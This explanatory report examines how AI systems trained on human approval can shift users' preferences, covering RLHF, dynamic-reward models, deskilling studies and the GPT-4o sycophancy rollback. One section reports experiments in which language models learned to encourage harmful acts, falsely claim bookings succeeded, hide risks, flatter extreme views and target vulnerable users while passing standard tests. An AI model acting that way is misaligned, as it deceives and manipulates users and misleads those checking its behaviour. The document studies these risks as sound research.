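# Aligning AI to people whose preferences are shaped by relying on it

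## What does it mean that the target of alignment moves?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with what people prefer, value or intend. Most of this work takes people's preferences as given. Engineers gather evidence of what people want from their choices or ratings, then train a system to provide it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this ignores how preferences change and how AI systems help change them. Someone who relies on an assistant for a year may come to write less well, or to believe or care about different things. Engineers then use that person's new judgments as evidence when they next adjust the system. The alignment target, meaning whatever the AI is supposed to serve, has therefore moved, partly because of the AI itself.

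A preference, such as wanting the early train, is a ranking of options or outcomes that a person holds, states or shows by choosing. A value, such as thinking it wrong to keep people waiting, is a more basic and lasting principle that a person uses to judge many situations.

### How human approval enters training

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives an example in which people rank ten outputs by helpfulness, and training then pushes the model toward outputs like the top-ranked ones, without anyone defining "helpfulness". The paper reports that all the leading AI labs use RLHF.

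*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts how people would judge it. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score high. From that point the reward model stands in for the annotators, because it can score far more answers than anyone could read.

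Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, and some have the model improve itself using a set of written principles. Others replace the annotators with AI raters, mainly to save time and money, though *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such raters may miss finer points of what people value. These methods rely less on human approval but still depend on it, since people write the principles and decide whether the finished assistant is good enough.

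*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies two of the assumptions behind RLHF: that human raters recognize good performance when they see it, and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Much of the technical literature focuses on problems with the reward model, but the assumption about raters becomes harder to defend when using the assistant changes the person.

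User approval still matters after a system is released. Developers often judge a deployed system by how many tasks it completes, how often users disapprove and how users otherwise behave, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Personalization needs no retraining. OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers facts about its users and tailors its answers to them, and Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, describes a new version that also revises those memories over time. Memory can adapt answers to one person from one conversation to the next, while retraining is slow and pools the judgments of many people.

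### The loop

Put reliance and adjustment together and they form a circle with four steps:

1. A person comes to rely on an assistant, using it regularly for tasks or judgments.
2. The person's skills, beliefs or values change.
3. The person's requests and ratings change with them.
4. Retraining or memory adjusts the system to the new requests and ratings, and the person goes on relying on the adjusted system.

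Suppose a user named Ruth writes a long letter to her brother overseas every month. One busy spring, she starts giving her assistant a few notes and having it draft the letter. A year later, she finds it hard to start from a blank page and is slower to notice when a draft could have come from anybody. The assistant's suggestions have given her the idea that busy people do not read long letters. She also cares less than she used to about whether the words are her own, and would now say that what matters is that her brother hears from her. So she asks for something short, approves the first draft and gives it a thumbs-up. The assistant saves a note that Ruth likes brief messages that are ready to send. Next month's draft is shorter and needs nothing from her, so she has even less reason to write. If the company also trains on ratings like hers, other people's assistants shift slightly in the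 same direction.

Each of these steps looks like good service, which is what makes the loop hard to see from inside. A little algebra shows why. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a modelling paper from Google DeepMind, represent a user's values by a position V and the assistant's picture of those values by a position M. At each round both positions move:

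M(new) = M + λ(V − M)

V(new) = V + α(M − V)

Here λ is the speed at which the assistant learns about the user, and α is the strength with which it pulls the user toward its own picture. The full model also includes the influence of other people, lessons from experience and random drift. Without these, and with λ and α small, the gap between V and M is multiplied by 1 − α − λ each round, and the two converge to (λV₀ + αM₀)/(λ + α), where V₀ and M₀ are the starting positions.

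Suppose that Ruth starts at 10 on a scale of how much she wants to write her own letters, and the assistant's estimate of her preference starts at 0. Let λ be 0.1 and α be 0.3. The two values meet at 2.5. The assistant's estimate is now exactly right, but Ruth's preference has moved three quarters of the way toward the assistant's original estimate. Anyone who measured only the fit between assistant and user would record a complete success. These numbers are made up, and experiments would be needed to measure how strong the pull is on real people.

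Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of the loop for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. An alert supervisor reads a plan and may refuse it, but a tired one approves it quickly and accepts a justification if it reads fluently. If developers count those approvals as successes, training favors confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as potential. They argue from studies of the separate links and have no case in which anyone followed a system and its users through the whole loop.

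### Early statements of the problem

The worry predates chatbots. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) raised it about the social media algorithms that choose what people see, which companies typically design to maximize the chance of a click. Besides learning what a user likes, such an algorithm can score higher by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict, and Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in this way. He reasoned from what the objective rewards, so his argument depends on whether an algorithm can find and use such an effect. He also listed political consequences, including the resurgence of fascism, which is a far bigger claim that the passage states in a single sentence.

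Later in the book, Russell explains that a machine might set out to alter preferences because altered preferences can be easier to satisfy. Russell thinks a flat ban on influence will not work, because any useful machine changes people's experiences, and experiences change preferences. When preferences shift between a decision and its results, it is unclear whether the earlier or the later ones should govern. It is also unclear how anyone could rationally choose such a shift, since a person who prefers A to B has no obvious reason to undergo something that will make her choose B. In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) returns to the first problem and asks whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. Russell also imagines people growing steadily feebler as machines take over running their civilization, partly because people keep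 asking for machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued that any attempt to align AI with human preferences is futile if it ignores that AI can change them. They called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how this happens. Their framework connects preferences to behavior, capability (a person's mental and physical skills) and the surroundings in which people choose. Preferences and behavior shape each other. Practice builds skill, and people tend to avoid what they find difficult and like what comes easily. This covers most of Ruth's story, but the supporting evidence comes from general behavioral science, and the AI systems considered in the paper were mostly recommenders. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and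 colleagues (2024) formalized the problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which an AI's actions can change the standard by which a person judges them.

The feeds that Russell first had in mind select among things other people made, whereas an assistant writes the text itself, explains it, and remembers the person it is writing for. Tomašev and colleagues regard this as a different kind of risk.

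### Skill, belief and value

Carroll and colleagues use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This broad term is convenient for proofs, but it helps to separate changes in skill, belief and value when deciding what has gone wrong and what anyone might do about it.

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, makes ratings less reliable. Ruth still wants a letter that sounds like her, but her thumbs-up no longer tracks whether she got one. The target hasn't moved, though a system trained on her ratings will still shift. In principle, the remedy is to test her unaided judgment or ask someone whose judgment is still sharp. Franklin and colleagues add the complication that if people come to prefer what is easy for them, losing a skill may eventually lead them to lose the wish to use it.

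When a person's beliefs change, so do their preferences about how to reach their goals. Ruth asks for short messages because she now thinks her brother won't read long ones, but she still wants to stay close to him. If her belief is true, she has learned something and the assistant should follow her new request. If it is false, the assistant can do exactly what she asks while she and her brother drift apart. Someone could find out which is the case by asking her brother. Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs as a separate variable in their model for tracking people over time, though they allow that beliefs and preferences often drive each other.

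When a person's values change, so do the ends that alignment should serve. Ruth used to think that a letter should cost the writer some effort, and now she does not. She can't settle which view is right by asking her brother or taking a test. Her earlier self might regret the change, while her present self is content with it, so an assistant that faithfully serves one will disappoint the other. This is the hardest of the three cases for alignment because correcting errors does not resolve it.

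In all of these cases, a log of ratings shows only that Ruth approves short, ready-made letters. Two other explanations would produce the same ratings. One is noise, since people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked laypeople over several days who should receive a kidney in hypothetical cases, and concluded that their choices alone could not explain why their preferences had changed. The other is that Ruth may have realized she never much enjoyed writing letters. Russell calls this preference update, where a person learns more about her own preferences, and distinguishes it from preference change, where the preferences themselves become different. An assistant that resisted every shift in Ruth's ratings would also hinder that kind of discovery.

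### Reliance without dependence, influence without intent

Reliance is regular use, and it may be reasonable. Dependence is reliance so strong that a person functions or judges poorly without the AI, or is distressed by its absence. Ruth relies on her assistant when she lets it draft a letter in a busy month, but she depends on it if she cannot write a condolence note during an outage. The loop needs only reliance to start. Dependence makes the loop harder to notice, because a person who never works unaided has nothing to compare the assistant's work with.

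Manipulation is narrower than influence. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. One test they consider, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. They add that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may be glad that an argument changed her mind, but angry if a technique she was never aware of led her to the same view.

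Nobody in Ruth's case set out to change her. The company wanted satisfied users, and the assistant produced what she approved of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the loop they describe can also weaken judgment without any developer intending it, because trouble starts whenever what is measured, such as approval, diverges from what is intended, such as a correct action that someone has properly checked. A rule against deliberate manipulation would therefore not prevent much of the loop.

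### Choices that the user no longer makes

So far the user has made the requests, but by late 2026 that is no longer always true. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On December 2 OpenAI made them available on its cheaper Plus plan. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots learn what matters to a user and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot detects that the price of a recently bought television has dropped, checks the store's policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

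This changes what happens in the third step of the loop. If Ruth's agent notices her brother's birthday, writes a greeting and holds it for her approval, the agent has decided to write, chosen the moment and worded the message, and Ruth has only tapped to approve it. People who face many such approvals stop paying close attention, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as approval fatigue. When an agent acts without asking, the person doesn't even give approval. Russell counts inaction among the behavior from which a machine can learn what people want. But if Ruth lets a greeting stand, she may have liked it, she may not have read it, or she may no longer be able to say what she would have written instead.

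## Why would training on approval reward changing what people want?

Russell worried that a machine might change people's preferences because the new ones are easier to satisfy. Training on approval allows this, because it rewards a high rating whether the system earned it by serving the person better or by changing what she wants. Whether training favors changing people depends on whose judgment determines the rating and how far into the future the training counts ratings.

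### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe step-by-step decisions as a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states the world can be in, a set A of actions, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. Because R never changes, the question of whose score to use doesn't arise.

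The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in:

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from cognitive state θ to θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so a person can score the same event differently once their cognitive state changes.

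In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he always wants to see them, even if he stopped being one.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because one version of him wants the AI always to do nothing and the other wants the opposite.

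They define influence relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person would have changed had the AI done nothing. A policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her reward function might develop, relative to this baseline. An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy, not just some, influences the person. Neither definition implies that the influence is bad, and a good tutor would meet both.

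### Whose standard does the scoring?

A designer who wants a best policy for Bob must decide which Bob scores each step. One option is real-time reward, where the Bob of each moment scores that moment. Over a horizon of H steps, the total is

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work roughly like this, because each click comes from the user as he is when he clicks.

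The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the natural Bob is still the judge. Each later one scores 100 from the influenced Bob. Over H steps, influence therefore scores a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). If doing nothing scores 0, influence scores lower over one step, the same over two, and higher over three or more.

Another option is final reward, which uses Bob's preferences at the end to score everything, including what happened before he changed. The formula is the same except that θ_H replaces θₜ. Even the first conspiracy theory then earns 100, because by the end Bob no longer objects to it.

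| Steps (H) | Do nothing | Influence, real-time reward | Influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

The result does not depend on the exact value of doing nothing. If doing nothing were worth 10 a step, influence would still win under real-time reward from the third step, by 100 to 30. Carroll and colleagues use that value in a companion example with the same structure, about a tired woman on a couch whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges until she has had one, and then she is glad to get them. Many readers who object to what happens to Bob will approve of this, so we can't tell from the formal structure alone which influence is acceptable.

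Real-time reward can even favor a change that a person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores everything more generously, giving 25 to being left alone and 20 to more influence. She would rather be left alone in both cases, but she gives more points after being influenced whatever the AI does, so the policy that maximizes real-time reward keeps influencing her until the last step. Adding up her scores from before and after the change assumes that a point is worth the same in both, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute this assumption.

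Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered her or sounded authoritative, it has already affected her by the time she scores it. Carroll and colleagues concede that treating every word as a step that might alter the reader stretches the idea of preference change. Kanwal and Tran read the framework as showing that choosing a training method also means choosing which preferences count. Learning from demonstrations favors a person's early preferences, RLHF favors those she has after the interaction, and engagement training favors those she has in the moment.

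Other options include scoring by the person's initial standards or by the standards she would have had without the AI. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's case suggests that a system that looks further ahead has more reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this (Theorem 1) for a simple class of situations. The person has two possible reward functions, the result of every action is certain, and one action moves her permanently from the first reward function to the second. If some policy would earn a higher long-run average of real-time reward after the change than any policy could earn without the change, then for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes her.

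The proof works because the reward lost in changing someone is finite, while the gain recurs at every later step. Some made-up ratings for Ruth's letters illustrate this. At present she rates the best possible letters 7 out of 10. With looser standards she would rate quick drafts 9, but getting her there takes three months of drafts that she rates 3. Over H months, changing her gives a total of 9 + 9(H − 3), or 9H − 18, and serving her as she is gives 7H. The totals are equal at nine months, and from the tenth month on, changing her gives the higher total. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

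A partial remedy is myopic reward, which scores each action by the person's standard at that moment and ignores everything afterward. It would protect the natural Bob, who dislikes the first conspiracy theory, but it would keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who had already come to like them.

Making a system myopic also doesn't stop influence that raises reward immediately. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers every later score. A myopic system chooses clickbait because it doesn't count those later scores, while a system that looks further ahead chooses the news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

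Lengthening the horizon has its own risk, and no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. A system that learns to avoid clickbait because of its long-term losses can also learn to promote habit-forming content because of its long-term gains. A longer horizon gives the system time to influence people slowly and benefit from it, but also takes in any delayed losses. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

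### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

A system designed to look only one step ahead may not behave that way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the data they will later receive, for example by changing their users. It describes an incentive as present if some behavior would raise the system's score, and as revealed if the training method can find and reinforce that behavior. An incentive can be present but hidden for years, until an engineer changes the training method for an unrelated reason.

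The researchers tested this with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and the ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, but they didn't change each learner's own objective. With large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, partly because the outer loop selected on results over a longer period than any learner's own objective covered. One common learning method, set to ignore the future, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without the outer loop.

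Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, seeing an article on a topic increases a user's interest in that topic, and people who like what they see use the service more. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. This happened only when accuracy exceeded 60%. The experiment shows that a different training method can produce more change in the same users with the same measure of success. It does not show how changeable real readers are, because the researchers wrote users' changeability into the simulation.

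As a remedy, the researchers also tried repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

Companies also run an outer loop, much like population-based training, when they try several versions of an assistant on the public and keep the most popular. If the trial lasts long enough for users' preferences to change, the winner may be the version that changed them, even if nobody trained any version to do so.

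### Language models trained on simulated approval

Toy models can show that an incentive exists, but not whether a language model would find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, let it talk to more users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

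- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In conversations about a risky decision, users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks.
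- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then set most of the therapy users to reward honest advice. When only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave it only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behavior would barely show up in an average over all users, and in this version the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

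Neither remedy the researchers tried was reliable. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

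When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning privately, the reasoning almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence about the model's intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

The main limitation is that the researchers simulated the users and chose their weaknesses. They acknowledge that the risky-decision setting is unrealistic. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead real human raters on factual and coding questions. More important for the loop, the therapy users already wanted encouragement, so the model exploited that preference without having to create one. The booking model changed users' beliefs, which counts as influence in a DR-MDP, but not their values. The experiments are therefore good evidence that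 training leads models to win approval they don't deserve, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to slowly change what people care about.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

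OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

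User approval contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the update as well as to its training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it on that basis, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode confirms that training on approval can reward agreement in a real product. It cannot show whether the model changed anyone's preferences, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days and published no measurements of the users.

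### The objection that training is short-sighted

This argument may not apply to chatbots. Standard RLHF scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't reward a system for spending three months lowering Ruth's standards to get better ratings later. The experiments partly support this objection. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. However, they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result.

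Much of the harm doesn't require long-term planning. Williams and colleagues produced all their main results with conversations of one or two turns. A flattering answer wins approval immediately, just as a clickbait headline wins a click. If many such answers gradually change a person, the total change can be large even though no training step optimized for it.

Training a system to make one choice at a time can also have the same effect as training it to plan ahead, if each choice is scored by what happens later. Around 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session, which depended on everything that followed the recommendation. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its latest version will, under ideal conditions, produce the same policy as training it to plan the whole session.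 Real services don't fully meet those conditions, and nobody knows how close they come to this result. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant whose developer scored today's answers by whether users were still subscribed next month.

Developers also have good reasons to lengthen the horizon on purpose. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but by the logic of Theorem 1, it could also reward any lasting change that makes people easier to satisfy.

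### Influence as a side effect of helping

People can also change when the objective doesn't reward changing them. Suppose Ruth would be equally pleased with an assistant that writes her letters from notes and one that comments on her own drafts, but only the first would change her skills and tastes. The two policies tie for the highest score, and training happens to settle on the first. Ruth stops practicing, and her standards drift. There was no influence incentive, because the second policy would have scored just as well without changing her.

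If Ruth is busy and rates finished letters higher, every highest-scoring policy writes them for her and so changes her. In this case the definition does count an incentive, even though the extra points come entirely from saving her time, not from lowering her standards. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition deliberately. Other researchers say an incentive exists only if the system could score differently by controlling the person's standards directly. They generally assume that accidental effects are less harmful than those that training selects for. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this always holds, and point to a simulated recommender in which it did not.

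The distinction affects which remedies can work. Krueger and colleagues separate removing an incentive to change people from forbidding the change or giving the system an incentive to preserve people as they are. They often prefer removal, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. With the incentive removed, training would no longer favor an assistant for lowering Ruth's standards, but it would still favor finished letters if she was glad of the time they saved. Analyzing the objective cannot show how much skill she would lose, because that is a question about people.

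## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills and judgment?

Ruth had an AI assistant write her first drafts, and a year later she found it hard to start from a blank page. She had been doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work such as remembering, reasoning or judging to an outside tool. Writing a shopping list is also cognitive offloading, and it does little harm. By late 2026 researchers had run many experiments on whether offloading to AI is more harmful, and their results do not all agree.

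### How offloading could weaken a skill

One explanation is that an AI assistant can take away practice by removing the parts of a task that feel like a struggle. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws on a long-standing finding that these parts, such as recalling a fact or finding one's own mistake, often produce the most durable learning.

Offloading may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest that after people watch an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it alone feels slower and harder than before. That makes them more likely to offload the next task, which makes unaided work feel harder still. Liu and colleagues also argue that people learn what they are capable of by working through problems alone, so those who rarely do may misjudge their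 ability.

There is some evidence that people who have relied on AI overestimate how well they do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with an AI's help and then without it. In the unassisted game, they did not reliably outperform players who had never had the AI's help, but they rated their own success higher. Those who had scored best with the AI tended to score worse without it.

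Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for a novice's failure to acquire a skill in the first place. This distinction matters for reading the evidence because most experiments compare people who practiced with AI to people who practiced without it. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that the AI group can do worse in such a comparison even if both groups improved. To show deskilling, researchers have to measure people's unaided skill before and after they start using AI.

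### Older evidence from automation

Researchers studied these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. They found that people watch a machine less closely when it usually works, and called this complacency. They also described automation bias, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as trusting an algorithm's output too much and accepting its recommendations without properly evaluating them.

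There is also evidence of lost skill in aviation. Trattner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that flying skills decline in automated cockpits when pilots seldom practice them. Cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, declined most. This is a problem because pilots most need those skills when the automation fails and they have to take over.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Trattner also cites, found that the effects of automation depend on how much of a task people automate and at what stage. An autopilot takes over a fairly fixed part of a pilot's work, but a chatbot can gather the facts, weigh them, recommend a choice and write the justification, so the user decides how much of the work to do herself.

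### What happens when the AI disappears

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In Experiment 1, everyone received 15 fraction problems. One group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

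The table shows the average share of the final three problems that people solved or skipped in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2: fractions, revised design | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

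The large gap in Experiment 1 is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could solve three by copying its answers, so weak participants stayed in the AI group but were excluded from the other. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The researchers acknowledge this flaw.

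In Experiment 2, the researchers tested everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and used that test to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of solutions that group had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups were interrupted. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping did not. Experiment 3 found both effects again with reading questions, in a smaller sample. The evidence that people solve fewer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

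After Experiment 2, participants reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly took answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who chose hints may have been keener or more able, so we can't conclude from this that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI, although both had worked unaided. This is most likely because stronger or more motivated people chose to ignore the AI. The groups had scored about the same on the opening test, but three easy problems are a poor measure of ability or motivation.

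The groups may have differed because the one without AI had just practiced on a dozen problems, while many people in the other had been copying answers and then lost the will to work for themselves. That is more plausible than people forgetting fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up over months of use.

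### Learning something new with AI

Programmers often use AI for work they don't yet know how to do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two coding tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz.

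Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who coded by hand averaged 67%. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The engineers without AI had run into more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that fixing these taught them to debug.

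Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain things, or checked their understanding of the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. As in the fractions trial, the engineers chose their own approach, and some of the groups had only two to four members. The quiz came right after the task, so it did not measure what they would have known a month later.

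A larger experiment found the opposite overall effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI right afterward. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher on another test and wrote better essays on the topic. Most of those who used AI used it as a tutor. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later.

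The instructions may explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on how well they performed, including on tests they would take unaided. Shen and Tamkin told the engineers to expect a quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Contractor and Reyes also gave both groups the same amount of time, and the students with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing. Outside an experiment, people often use AI to finish early.

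### Studies over weeks, months and years

Relying on AI appears to have weakened the skills of students on a commercial learning platform, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. A general decline in ability would not explain the rise, so students were probably getting help from AI on the unsupervised tests. However, the researchers did not control who used AI and had to infer its effect from differences between kinds of problems and tests.

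Other long studies point in the same direction. Fan describes a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. Trattner cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Students started at different times, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have scored without AI.

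Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues of people checking claims in conversation with an AI. They became more accurate while the AI was helping, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve over the month. They did worse over the weeks on new claims they checked immediately after using the AI. The study had no group working without AI for the whole period, so the decline might have come from boredom or harder material.

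Some widely discussed studies offer weaker evidence. A 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues of people writing essays with ChatGPT had a small sample, as Liu and colleagues note, so its results could easily be overturned. Liu and colleagues also classify Gerlich's 2025 work on AI use and critical thinking as correlational, so it doesn't show whether AI weakens people's thinking or people who dislike hard thinking use more AI.

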